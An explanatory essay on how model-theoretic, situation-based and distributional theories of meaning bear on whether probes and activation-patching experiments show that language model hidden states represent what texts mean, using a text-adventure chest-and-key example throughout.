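# Model-theoretic and relational theories of meaning in the interpretation of neural networks

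## What it means to find meaning inside a neural network

Theories of meaning try to explain what words and sentences mean and why. Philosophers and linguists developed them for human languages, but they are now relevant to neural networks because researchers can recover the situation a text describes from the numbers a network computes while processing the text. Whether the network thereby represents what the text means depends on which theory of meaning one accepts.

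In a passage written like a text adventure game, a room contains a chest with only an old key inside. The next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions this. The story can continue with the player trying the key in a lock, but not with the player taking an apple out of the chest. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave texts of this kind to two language models and trained a small classifier to recover facts such as *the chest is empty* from the networks' internal numbers, often with success. More recently, *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the state of a story after every sentence.

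So some pattern of numbers correlates with the chest being empty, but it is a further claim that the pattern *means* that the chest is empty. When Andreas, one of the researchers, presented these results in the lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), a listener raised this worry, asking how one knows that the classifier detects a particular state and not something else that occurs with it.

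### Language models, hidden states, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It does this in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers (a vector) for every token from the vectors in the layer before. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the lowest layers, the hidden state for "chest" depends mostly on the word itself, while higher layers add information from other words in the passage. Training only adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of text, and nobody programs the network to keep track of what is in the chest.

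One can also think of a hidden state as a point in space. If it consists of 1,000 numbers, the space has 1,000 dimensions, and each number gives the point's position along one of them. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that one pair of hidden states can then be described as closer together than another pair.

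A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from a language model's hidden states, while keeping the model fixed. To find out whether the hidden states carry information about the chest, researchers collect many passages, label each by whether the chest ends up empty, and store the hidden state for the word "chest". They then train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state, and test it on passages not used in training.

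The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "empty" if the total is above zero. For example, if the hidden state is (0.5, −1, 2), the weights are (1, −1, 0.5) and the constant is −1, the total is 0.5 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe outputs "empty".

Probes are kept this simple because a powerful classifier could compute the state of the chest from traces of the words, so its success would reveal little about the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a common check in which researchers assign the labels at random, so that a probe can only succeed by memorising, and subtract the score on this control task from the score on the real one. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones provides little evidence about the model. Results also depend on what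 researchers look for and where. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden state just before an answer encoded the contents of the box in question, but not those of all the boxes in the story.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses the information that the probe finds, a problem Belinkov raises. The information could be present in the hidden state as a by-product, with no effect on the next word.

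In an intervention, the researcher changes a hidden state directly and checks whether the network's output changes as predicted. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a variant called activation patching. In the chest example, the researcher runs the language model on two texts, one in which the player picks up the key and one in which the player leaves it there, and records which continuation the model gives a higher probability in each case. The researcher then runs the model on the second text again, but replaces a hidden state with the corresponding one from the first text. If the output shifts towards the continuation that fits the first text, the replaced state played a causal part in the prediction.

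A standard measure of the shift uses the log-probability of the continuation that suits the first text minus the log-probability of the one that suits the second. This difference is *a* when the model runs on the first text, *b* when it runs on the second, and *p* when it runs on the second with the patch. The measure is (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), which is 0 if the patch leaves the difference at *b* and 1 if it moves the difference all the way to *a*. If *a* = 2, *b* = −2 and *p* = 1, the measure is 3/4.

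### What correlation leaves open

"Goes along with" has an exact version in information theory. Two variables carry mutual information when the value of one reduces uncertainty about the value of the other:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, its average unpredictability, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. If the chest ends up empty in half of the passages, its state has an entropy of one bit. If the chest's state can always be determined from the hidden state, the remaining entropy is zero, and the hidden state carries the whole bit.

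Yetman (2025), *Representation in large language models*, uses smoke and fire to introduce mutual information, then argues that representation requires more than this. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation does not seem to be symmetric, since a map of Toronto is about Toronto but Toronto is not about the map. Mutual information is also very common. The same map carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but does not represent the ink.

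Interventions eliminate some candidate meanings by ruling out information that has no influence on the output, but they don't obviously leave only one. Suppose the patch works and the network continues as though the chest were empty. The hidden state may mean that the chest is empty, that the phrase "out of the chest" is now unlikely, or that certain statements about the chest have occurred in the passage. In simple stories these conditions tend to occur together, and any of them could explain the changed output. Andreas conceded something similar in reply to the listener, saying that the hidden states for an object probably retain the latest text about it and the implications of that text. He added that the states are structured and do affect the network's output.

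*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a mapping between a network's internal states and states of the world does not by itself establish representation, because networks with similar internal geometry may be sensitive to different properties of their input.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use philosophers' distinction between the vehicle and the content of a representation. The *vehicle* is the internal item that represents something, such as a hidden state or a direction in the space of hidden states. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as the chest's being empty. Probes and interventions are good at finding candidate vehicles, but the content is harder to determine. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which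 makes them easy to confuse.

### Isomorphism and weaker matches of structure

According to one influential proposal about content, a map represents a region because the two share a structure. Hidden states may represent a situation for the same reason.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of the elements of two structures that preserves all the chosen relations in both directions. For example, three moments in a story, 6:00, 12:00 and 18:00, can be paired in order with three numbers from a network, 2, 5 and 9. One moment is earlier than another exactly when its number is less than the other's, so the pairing is an isomorphism for the relations *earlier than* and *less than*. As Williams notes, the pattern of the relations must match, but the relations themselves may differ, as time order and numerical order do here.

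Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that the notion of isomorphism is underspecified until someone stipulates which structure the pairing has to preserve. If the pairing in the example must also preserve the relation *halfway between*, it is no longer an isomorphism, since noon lies halfway between 6:00 and 18:00 but 5 does not lie halfway between 2 and 9. In Isaac's own example, the whole numbers can be paired one-to-one with the fractions, so the two are isomorphic as sets. They are not isomorphic as orderings, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3.

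A structural correspondence is a relation-preserving mapping that may be partial or approximate. Isomorphism is its strictest case. Suppose the network's numbers for the three moments are 2, 9 and 9. Noon and evening now share a number, so the mapping is not one-to-one. It still preserves the relation *no later than*, because whenever one moment is no later than another, its number is no greater. The reverse does not hold, since evening's number is no greater than noon's even though evening is later. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this one direction a homomorphism. Measurements on real networks are usually messier. If the numbers are 2, 9 and 8, the mapping gets two of the three orderings right and one wrong, so it is only an approximate structural correspondence.

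These definitions compare relations with relations. It would be a different thing to compare single items, and to hold that an internal state represents a chest by being like a chest. No list of numbers is wooden or has a lid, so this does not get far with networks. But the similarities *among* several things can match the similarities among the hidden states for them, as with these invented figures for a chest, a crate and an apple:

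| Pair | Difference between the things, as people rate it | Distance between the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| chest and crate | 1 | 0.3 |
| crate and apple | 7 | 1.9 |
| chest and apple | 8 | 2.1 |

Both columns rank the pairs in the same order, although no hidden state resembles an apple. Such a match is usually called a second-order isomorphism. Neuroscientists look for it with representational similarity analysis. As *The topology of representational geometry* explains, this method builds a table of pairwise similarities or differences for each of two systems and then compares the tables, commonly by rank correlation. According to *Representational geometry*, researchers therefore do not need to establish beforehand which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network. Because correlation comes in degrees, the method usually finds an approximate structural correspondence rather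 than a strict isomorphism.

Three items can illustrate the idea but are too few to prove anything. Three unequal distances can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated tables will agree on the order about one time in six. Luck is a poor explanation for agreement between larger sets, though philosophers dispute whether even a perfect isomorphism could determine what a state is about.

### Which meanings, and what makes them so

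The phrase "theory of meaning" covers two kinds of theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* keeps apart. A semantic theory specifies what expressions mean. For English, it would state that "chest" refers to chests and that "The chest is empty" is true just when there is nothing in the chest. A foundational theory of meaning, which many philosophers call a metasemantic theory, identifies the facts that give expressions those meanings. It would explain what about English speakers makes "chest" a word for chests and not for keys. The philosopher David Lewis drew the distinction in 1970 and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics."

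The encyclopedia offers a comparison with table manners. An anthropologist visiting a distant community can describe which acts count as polite at the table. The anthropologist can also ask how a group comes to have one set of rules and not another, which a complete list of the rules would not explain.

Hidden states raise both questions, and each leads to a different dispute. The dispute over the semantic question is about what content to assign to the states. Li, Nye and Andreas took their answer from linguistics. They described each situation with logical propositions such as *empty(chest)*, labelled each one true, false or unknown, and trained the probe on those labels. Someone might object that the labels are too crude for what real sentences mean, or prefer another scheme. Experiments can contribute to this argument, since one scheme may be easier to recover from hidden states than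 another.

The labels, however, came from outside the network. For the adventure games, the program that runs the game supplied them. High accuracy shows that the labels fit the hidden states, but not what gives those states the content the labels describe, if they have it. Williams and colleagues illustrate this foundational question with an example: what makes an internal state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things? Possible answers include the state's relation to the network's inputs and its effect on behaviour.

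Two researchers can therefore accept all the same measurements and still disagree about whether hidden states have content. A researcher who thinks content comes from shared structure will give a lot of weight to a close match between hidden states and situations. One who thinks content requires contact with actual chests will conclude from the same match only that the network has organised its text well. More probing of the same kind will not settle the disagreement. Nor will the fact that the word "chest" already has a meaning, because that meaning comes from English speakers and would stay the same whatever happened inside the network. People don't use hidden states to communicate, so any content those states have must come from another source or come from speakers less directly.

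The two kinds of theory constrain each other. If a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, a network trained only on text has had access to those relations. If the meaning is a thing in the world, something has to connect the network to that thing.

This leaves three questions about the chest and the hidden state. Should one formalise meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true, by relations between words and situations, or by relations among words? If hidden states match the structure of a situation, is that enough for them to represent it? Does representation also require links to perception and action?

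## Meaning as truth conditions in a logical model

Someone who understands "The chest is empty" can tell situations where the sentence would be true from those where it would be false, even without knowing whether a particular chest is empty. In *Semantics and Deep Learning* (2024), Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno describe this ability as the intuitive basis of the most widespread approach to linguistic meaning.

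Model-theoretic semantics, the formal version of this approach, defines a sentence's meaning by the logical models or possible worlds in which the sentence is true. Its central definition is the definition of truth for formal languages that the logician Alfred Tarski gave in the 1930s. Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague applied the same methods to English.

### Truth in a logical model

A logical model consists of a domain D, which is a set of objects, and an interpretation function I. The function assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate (such as "is old"), and a set of ordered pairs to each two-place predicate (such as "is in"). Suppose D contains a chest *c*, a key *k* and an apple *a*. For simplicity, we treat "the chest", "the key" and "the apple" as their names. Let I assign {*k*} to "is old" and {(*k*, *c*)} to "is in". In this logical model,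 the key is old and in the chest, and nothing else is old or in anything.

Tarski's definition settles the truth of simple sentences first and works up from there:

- In(key, chest) is true if and only if the pair (I(key), I(chest)) belongs to I(In). The pair is (*k*, *c*), so the sentence is true. In(apple, chest) is false, because (*a*, *c*) is not in the set.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true if and only if φ is not true.
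- φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true if and only if both parts are true.

The quantified sentence "Something is in the chest" does not name the thing in the chest, so logicians write it with a variable, as ∃x In(x, chest). In(x, chest) is neither true nor false until x has a value. Tarski therefore evaluated formulas relative to an assignment, which gives each variable a value. ∃x φ is true relative to an assignment α if and only if φ is true relative to some assignment that differs from α at most in the value of x. In the example, In(x, chest) is false when x is *c* or *a* but true when x is *k*, so something is in the chest. For "everything", φ must be true for every value of x. "Everything in the chest is old" is true because the only thing in the chest is *k*, and *k* is old.

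Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every logical model in which all the premises are true. "The key is in the chest" entails "Something is in the chest" because, in any logical model where (I(key), I(chest)) belongs to I(In), giving x the value I(key) makes In(x, chest) true. The same premise does not entail "The apple is not in the chest", because in at least one logical model both the key and the apple are in the chest.

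Other entailments depend on what particular words mean. In the lecture slides *Semantic Values and Model-Theoretic ‘Semantics’*, Zimmermann (2014) discusses the inference from "Everyone is married" to "Nobody is a bachelor". The definitions above allow I to put the same person in the set of married people and the set of bachelors. To get the entailment, theorists add a meaning postulate, which excludes logical models that contain a married bachelor. The theory then makes the right prediction, but only because whoever wrote the postulate already knew what "bachelor" means.

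### Building sentence meanings from word meanings

A simple logical model like this determines only whether a sentence is true as things stand, so it doesn't distinguish between true sentences with different meanings. Predicates raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which "cordate" means a creature with a heart and "renate" a creature with a kidney. If every creature with one organ also has the other, the two words apply to exactly the same things. Yet "All cordates are renates" is informative, unlike "All cordates are cordates".

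Possible worlds distinguish the meaning of "has a heart" from that of "has a kidney". A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and some possible worlds contain animals with hearts but no kidneys. Montague's logical models include a set of such worlds, and the interpretation gives each expression an extension at every world: an object for a name, a set for a predicate, a truth value for a sentence. An expression's intension is the function that maps each world to the expression's extension there. The intension of a sentence amounts to the set of worlds in which it is true.

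In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) replaced worlds with "indices", which specify a world along with a time, a place, a speaker and other features of context. Indices handle sentences such as "I am Porky", which is true only if Porky says it. Lewis then showed how to compute the intension of "Porky grunts" from its parts. The intension of "Porky" is a function from each index to the thing that "Porky" names there. "Grunts" combines with a name to make a sentence, so its intension is a function from name intensions to sentence intensions. Applying this function to the intension of "Porky" yields the intension of "Porky grunts", which gives the value true at exactly those indices where the thing named "Porky" is something that grunts at the index's world and time.

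Compositionality is the general principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. It explains how a finite vocabulary can yield meanings for endlessly many sentences. Lewis used the same rule, applying a function to an argument, for adjectives, adverbs and phrases like "every pig". The adjective "alleged" shows why the functions have to operate on intensions. Suppose all Communists happen to be Maoists and vice versa. The two nouns then apply to the same people, but an alleged Communist need not be an alleged Maoist, so the meaning of "alleged" can't be a function of only the set of people a noun applies to.

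Even intensions are too coarse to be meanings. "Snow is white or it isn't" and "Grass is green or it isn't" are both true at every index, so they have the same intension. Lewis proposed to identify a meaning with a tree that records the intensions of the whole expression and each of its parts. The two sentences have different trees because "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" have different intensions. One drawback is that a double negation no longer means the same as the plain affirmative, but Lewis was content to use trees for some purposes and intensions for others.

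### Why translation is not enough

Some linguists of the 1960s instead assigned words and sentences combinations of "semantic markers", so that "bachelor" might receive the markers ADULT, MALE and UNMARRIED. Lewis objected that markers are symbols in an artificial language, which he mockingly called Markerese, and that assigning them to English sentences is therefore translation. Someone can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true, just as a person who knows no Latin can memorise that two Latin sentences mean the same thing. Lewis concluded that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Markers seem to explain meaning only because readers recognise the English words in them.

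The same objection applies to treating a vector as a meaning. Suppose the meaning of "The chest is empty" is said to be the list of 1,000 numbers that a language model computes for it. Someone could memorise the numbers and still not know what an empty chest would be like. Truth conditions require a rule that maps the vector to a set of situations, and the numbers do not include that rule. A probe is roughly this kind of rule, but researchers train it on labels they already understand.

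In *Lexical Semantics and Model Theory*, Kornai and Kracht (2015) ask how a theory based on vectors can answer the charge that it is another Markerese. They propose to widen the notion of a logical model so that sentences can be interpreted in structures made of vectors or graphs. They also hypothesize that all meanings describe one common reality, so all truths must be compatible with one another. This constraint is weak, since a well-plotted novel is also consistent without being about actual events.

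Showing that vectors combine systematically would not answer Lewis either. He pointed out that his rule for "Porky grunts" would work just as well if the intensions were expressions of Markerese or ideas in someone's mind. Kornai and Kracht give an example with vectors, where they want the difference between "bigger" and "nicer" to equal the difference between "big" and "nice". Under some simplifying assumptions, this holds if adding "-er" shifts every adjective's vector by the same constant. A network could follow this rule perfectly even if nothing connected its vectors with the sizes of things.

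Lewis's argument counts against identifying a vector with the content of a sentence, but a vector could still have that content. English sentences are themselves strings of symbols, and they have truth conditions. An intermediate translation is not always a mistake either. As Abzianidze and colleagues note, some semanticists interpret English directly, while others first translate it into a logical language and then interpret the translation. A hidden state might serve as the logical formula, provided that something else serves as its interpretation.

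### Sentences as changes to an information state

So far each sentence has had its meaning in isolation. This causes trouble with "There is a key in the chest. It is old." A translation of the two sentences one at a time gives

∃x(Key(x) ∧ In(x, chest)) ∧ Old(x)

The last x lies outside the scope of the quantifier, so nothing connects "it" with the key. One could translate the whole passage at once, as "There is an old key in the chest", but then the second sentence would have no meaning of its own.

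In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim developed theories in which a listener builds up a record of the discourse, and later sentences add to it. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof then made this change part of the meanings themselves in dynamic predicate logic (1991). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) compares their treatment of quantifiers to the execution of a computer program. "There is an x" is an instruction to reset x to an arbitrary value. "x is a key" tests each assignment and discards those that fail. In the example the reset produces three assignments, with x = *c*, *k* or *a*, and the tests Key(x) and In(x, chest) leave only x = *k*. This value persists into the next sentence, so Old(x) correctly tests the key.

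The same approach applies to facts. An information state is the set of situations compatible with the text so far, and the meaning of a sentence is a function from one information state to another. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a chest, a key and an apple. Three yes-or-no facts (whether the key is in the chest, whether the apple is in the chest, and whether the apple is eaten) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

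| Situation | Key in chest | Apple in chest | Apple eaten | Status after "The only thing in the chest is a key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | impossible from the start |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | ruled out |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | remains |
| 4 | yes | no | no | remains |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | impossible from the start |
| 6 | no | yes | no | ruled out |
| 7 | no | no | yes | ruled out |
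| 8 | no | no | no | ruled out |

An eaten apple cannot be in the chest, which excludes situations 1 and 5 before the story begins and leaves six. The theorist has to add this constraint, like the rule that no bachelor is married, because logic alone does not exclude those situations. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is a key" then narrows the information state from {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8} to {3, 4}. The two remaining situations differ only in whether the apple is eaten.

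A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in all of the state's situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. After the update, it is true that the key is in the chest, false that the apple is in the chest, and unknown whether the apple has been eaten. The second result follows even though the sentence does not mention the apple. Li and colleagues used these three labels for their probes because they hypothesized that hidden states represent information states.

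"You pick up the key" changes the situations in the information state. It moves the key out of the chest in each one and leaves everything else the same, so 3 becomes 7 and 4 becomes 8. The new information state is {7, 8}, two situations that the earlier sentence had ruled out. If sentences could only rule situations out, the result would have to be a subset of {3, 4}, where the key is still in the chest. Neither item is in the chest in 7 or 8, so continuing the story with "You take the apple out of the chest" would give the empty set, which represents an inconsistent story.

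Dynamic semantics retains truth conditions. When a sentence only adds information, it is true in exactly those situations that remain after its update, so one can recover the classical meaning from the dynamic one. The framework does not specify what an information state physically is. According to the encyclopedia entry, it need not be inside a listener's head, since it could include part of the listener's surroundings.

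### What theorists take as given

Model-theoretic semantics accounts well for entailment, quantifiers, and how the truth of a sentence can determine facts it doesn't mention. It explains much less about why "key" stands for keys. In the example, I stipulated this by assigning *k* to "the key". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges the same limit in dynamic predicate logic, which takes the meaning of "horse" as given and doesn't address what it is to have the concept of a horse. Kornai and Kracht complain that for forty years semanticists left the mapping from elements of a logical model to reality largely unspecified.

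Zimmermann argues that quantifying over all logical models makes matters worse. A language could be like English except that "cat" and "mouse" have swapped meanings. Every logical model of English has a counterpart in which the two words' interpretations are exchanged, so the two languages have the same class of logical models. That class determines which sentences entail which, but not which word is about cats. (Philosophers use a related permutation argument against the idea that structure alone can determine what something represents.) A theorist can avoid the problem by choosing one logical model as the intended one, in which "cat" refers to cats, but this gives the words content only because the theorist already knows what they mean.

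Which logical model of a language is the intended one may depend on what its users refer to. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), suggests that a name denotes whatever its users refer to with it. This leaves open what makes them refer to one thing rather than another. A linguist who wants to explain entailment can reasonably stop there, but that is harder to do when interpreting hidden states, because nobody uses them to refer to anything.

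Another response is that logical models were never meant to reveal what meaning consists in. Salis (2025), in *Model-Based Semantics*, treats theories of meaning as scientific models of linguistic behaviour. A scientific model is a simplified device for explaining something, and the whole truth-conditional theory counts as one. The argument starts from the success of rival theories. A truth-conditional theory explains an assertion of "Snow is white" by what would make it true. An inferentialist theory explains "X is a dog" by what follows from it, such as "X is a mammal". Both can be formally rigorous, yet they give conflicting accounts of what constitutes meaning. Salis compares this with cases in science where incompatible models of one system all predict successfully, which makes success poor evidence that any of them is literally true. He concludes that the constitutive properties of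 meaning are "in the model" and not "in the world". Speakers do interpret one another and mean what they say, but truth conditions and inferential roles are tools for describing this, each suited to different purposes.

On this view, swapping "cat" and "mouse" is not a problem, because nobody should expect a tool to single out one correct interpretation. Compositionality becomes a modelling strategy rather than apparent evidence that words have fixed meanings in the world, though Salis leaves open how well this works. The step from rivalry to instrumentalism is less secure. Two conflicting theories cannot both be literally true, but one of them may be, even if no available evidence decides between them. Rival theories may also describe different aspects of the same thing.

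Zimmermann holds, more moderately, that some parts of a semantic theory correspond to something outside it and others do not. The intension of a declarative sentence is the information it conveys, and the extension of a definite description is the thing it refers to. But the value assigned to "every" is probably just a device for computing the right values for the larger expressions that contain it.

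If Salis is right, researchers can label situations with logical propositions and train probes on the labels without committing to any view of what meaning is. But a close fit between the labels and the hidden states would then show only that the labels are a useful description of the network. A different scheme, such as one based on inferences, might describe it equally well.

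## Meaning as a relation to situations or among words

Theorists who call meaning relational may have either of two ideas in mind. One is that meaning is a relation between utterances and situations in the world. English speakers use "The key is in the chest" to describe situations in which a certain key is in a certain chest, and the sentence's meaning consists in this connection. The other is that meaning consists in relations among expressions. On this view, "key" means what it does because of its links with "lock", "door" and "open", including the inference people make from "I've found the key" to "We can open the door".

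### Situation semantics

Jon Barwise and John Perry developed the idea of meaning as a relation to situations in the early 1980s as an alternative to possible-worlds semantics. A possible world settles every question of fact, but people usually talk about much less. Barwise points out in *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics* that someone can describe one dog in a red collar without saying anything about the dogs of Tibet. Perry (1998) explains in *Semantics, situation* that situations are limited parts or aspects of reality.

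The theory describes situations with infons, or units of information. An infon consists of a relation, the objects that may stand in it, and a polarity of 1 or 0. The infon ⟨⟨in, key, chest; 1⟩⟩ is the information that the key is in the chest, and ⟨⟨in, key, chest; 0⟩⟩ is the information that it is not. A situation *s* supports an infon σ, written *s* ⊨ σ, when σ is true of *s*. A situation may support neither of two opposite infons. In Tin and Akman's example in *Situations and Computation*, Alice is not in the room where they are writing, so the situation in the room does not settle whether she is eating ice cream.

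Information states leave a fact open differently, by including situations that disagree about it, even though each situation settles everything under discussion. Suppose a text reveals only that the key or the apple is in the chest. The information state then contains situations where the chest holds only the key, only the apple, or both, so "The key or the apple is in the chest" is true although each half is unknown. A single partial situation that settles neither half would lose this information. Situation semanticists instead interpret the "or" sentence as a set of partial situations, each containing at least one of the two facts. If a probe outputs "unknown" for both the key and the apple, the hidden state could resemble either an information state or a single partial situation. Researchers would have to probe for the "or" sentence to tell them apart.

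Partial situations also distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Tin and Akman give the example of "Bob is angry" and "Bob is angry, and he is shouting or not shouting." A situation that includes Bob's anger but nothing about his voice supports only the first. Lewis's trees of intensions also separate such sentences, so this is not a decisive advantage over possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* notes that infons look suspiciously like structured objects of the kind Lewis uses.

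Whether a statement is true can depend on which situation it is about. In a story repeated in the encyclopedia, Max, Emily and Sophie are playing cards while Claire plays in another game across town. Someone watching the first game mistakes Emily for Claire and says that Claire has the three of clubs. Claire happens to have that card, but the remark is still false if it is about the game the onlooker is watching.

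### Constraints and the meaning relation

According to Lindström's *Jon Barwise and John Perry, Situations and Attitudes*, Barwise and Perry also explain meaning as arising from regularities between types of situations, which they call constraints. One type of situation involves another if every actual situation of the first type is part of an actual situation of the second. Some constraints are necessary (kissing involves touching), some are laws of nature (smoke means fire), and some are conventional (the word "smoke" means smoke). Linguistic meaning depends on the conventional ones. People who are attuned to a constraint can use one situation to learn about another.

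This makes words a special case of something found throughout nature, which is attractive to anyone who wants to explain meaning without assuming it. But people can violate conventions. Someone may shout "smoke" by mistake when there is none, so the word does not involve smoke in the strict sense in which kissing involves touching. The definition of a constraint doesn't explain which uses of a word follow the convention and which break it, as an account of conventional meaning must.

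The meaning of a sentence, in this theory, is a relation with three places:

d, c ⟦I am sitting next to David⟧ e

Here *d* is the discourse situation, which includes the speaker, addressee, time and place. The speaker's connections, *c*, link the speaker's words and state of mind to things in the world, such as the person the speaker refers to as "David". Finally, *e* is the described situation. The relation holds if someone *a* is speaking in *d* at a time *t*, *c* connects *a*'s use of "David" with a person *b*, and *e* supports the infon that *a* is sitting next to *b* at *t*.

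Perry uses this sentence to illustrate the theory. Suppose two people say it:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse situation | Ruth speaks on a train at noon | Omar speaks in a cinema at eight |
| Connections | "David" refers to Ruth's brother | "David" refers to Omar's dentist |
| Described situations | Ruth is sitting next to her brother at noon | Omar is sitting next to his dentist at eight |

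The sentence has the same meaning both times because the same three-place relation applies. But once *d* and *c* are fixed, the relation picks out a different set of described situations for each speaker. Barwise and Perry call this set the interpretation of the utterance. If Ruth's brother has gone to buy coffee and a stranger named David has taken his seat, what Ruth says is false, even though she is sitting next to a David.

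A possible-worlds theorist can also explain how one sentence can be reused to say different things, as in the example. Lewis's indices include a speaker and a time, and the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's fixed meaning from what it expresses in a context. Lindström reports Scott Soames's argument that possible-worlds semantics with Kaplan's distinction handles phrases like "the murderer" as well as situation semantics does.

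### What the sets stand for

Situation semantics keeps logical models rather than replacing them with the world itself. Barwise calls it a "model theory", and the publisher of *Situations and Attitudes* (Barwise and Perry, 1999), a reissue of their 1983 book, describes the contents as "realistic model-theoretic semantics". The formal theory uses sets throughout. False sentences describe no real situation, so Barwise and Perry also need *abstract* situations, which they define within a weak form of set theory. An abstract situation is a set of triples ⟨*l*, ⟨*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ⟩, *i*⟩, where *l* is a location in space and time, *r* is a relation, the *x*s are objects and *i* is the polarity. One member of such a set might be ⟨the train at noon, ⟨sitting next to, Ruth, her brother⟩, 1⟩.

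Barwise and Perry disagree with Montague about what these sets stand for. They take real situations to be basic, and count an abstract situation as actual if it correctly and completely represents the facts of a real one. They accept no alternative realities. Barwise stresses that the functions he uses to represent situations apply to objects, properties and relations, not to words, so the set above contains Ruth, not the name "Ruth". Even the contrast with Montague is not essential to the formal method, since later semanticists have treated situations as parts of possible worlds.

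Barwise also had a computational objection to possible worlds. With only ten individuals and five worlds, there are 2¹⁰ sets of individuals, so there are (2¹⁰)⁵ = 2⁵⁰ ways to assign a set of talkers to each world. Each is a possible intension for "talks", and the intension of "rapidly" has to map every such intension to another. There are (2⁵⁰)^(2⁵⁰) functions that do this, and Barwise concluded that specifying even one was out of the question. This is a strong argument against writing the function out as a table, but a weaker one against systems that compute values only when they need them, as a short program can do for a function with infinitely many inputs.

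The theory's realism doesn't fully explain reference. In the example, *c* connects "David" with Ruth's brother by stipulation. Lindström finds a similar gap with predicates, where he says the book has no substantial theory of which properties and relations exist and which words correspond to them. Situation semantics thus explicitly includes reference in the meaning relation but leaves much of its explanation to another theory.

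If one applies the theory to hidden states, they most plausibly get their content indirectly, through texts. The chest in an adventure game does not exist, so no regularity can connect the network to it. But there may be a regularity between hidden states and texts, and the conventions of English connect those texts with the situations they describe.

### Meaning among words

Barwise rejected the idea that the meaning of an expression is a procedure in someone's head. He argued that programs have meanings but are not themselves meanings. Theorists who treat meaning as a relation among expressions or mental representations have to resist this argument, and can do so in several ways.

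The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure treated a language as a system in which each word gets its value from its contrasts with others. French *mouton* applies both to the animal and to its meat. English "sheep" has a different value because English also has "mutton" for the meat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning*, structuralist linguists who followed Saussure compared language to chess. They thought one could describe a word's role without looking outside the language, just as one can state the rules for a bishop without mentioning any player's psychology.

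In the 1950s linguists proposed the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with invented counts of how often pairs of words occur together:

| Occurs with | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
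| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column of numbers is the vector for one animal word. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. For "dog" and "cat" the sum is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The lengths are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the cosine is about 0.61, compared with about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

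Word2vec (2013) trains a small neural network to predict a missing word and uses the network's weights as word vectors. It gives each word one vector for all its uses. Modern language models compute a new vector, called a hidden state, for each occurrence of a word, so "glass" can have one vector in a sentence about wine and another in a sentence about windows. Grindrod and colleagues argue that these models are still fundamentally distributional because they start from vectors that capture how words occur across a large body of text.

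The hypothesis doesn't establish that distribution *is* meaning. "Dog" may occur near "bark" because it refers to animals that bark. The vectors would then record only the effects of a meaning that has some other source. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and set it aside.

According to Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, conceptual role semantics identifies the meaning of a representation with its role in an agent's perception, thought and decision-making. For example, someone who infers "p and q" from p together with q, and infers p from "p and q", is using "and" to mean conjunction. Block argues that scientific terms work similarly. Students learn to use "force", "mass" and "momentum" together to solve problems, because these terms can't be defined in other words.

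Philosophers disagree about which roles determine meaning. Gilbert Harman includes a representation's causal connections with the environment. Ned Block separates an internal role from an external component of meaning. Robert Brandom, whose version is known as inferentialism, explains roles in terms of social norms. On his view, the meaning of an assertion depends on what it commits the speaker to and what would entitle the speaker to make it.

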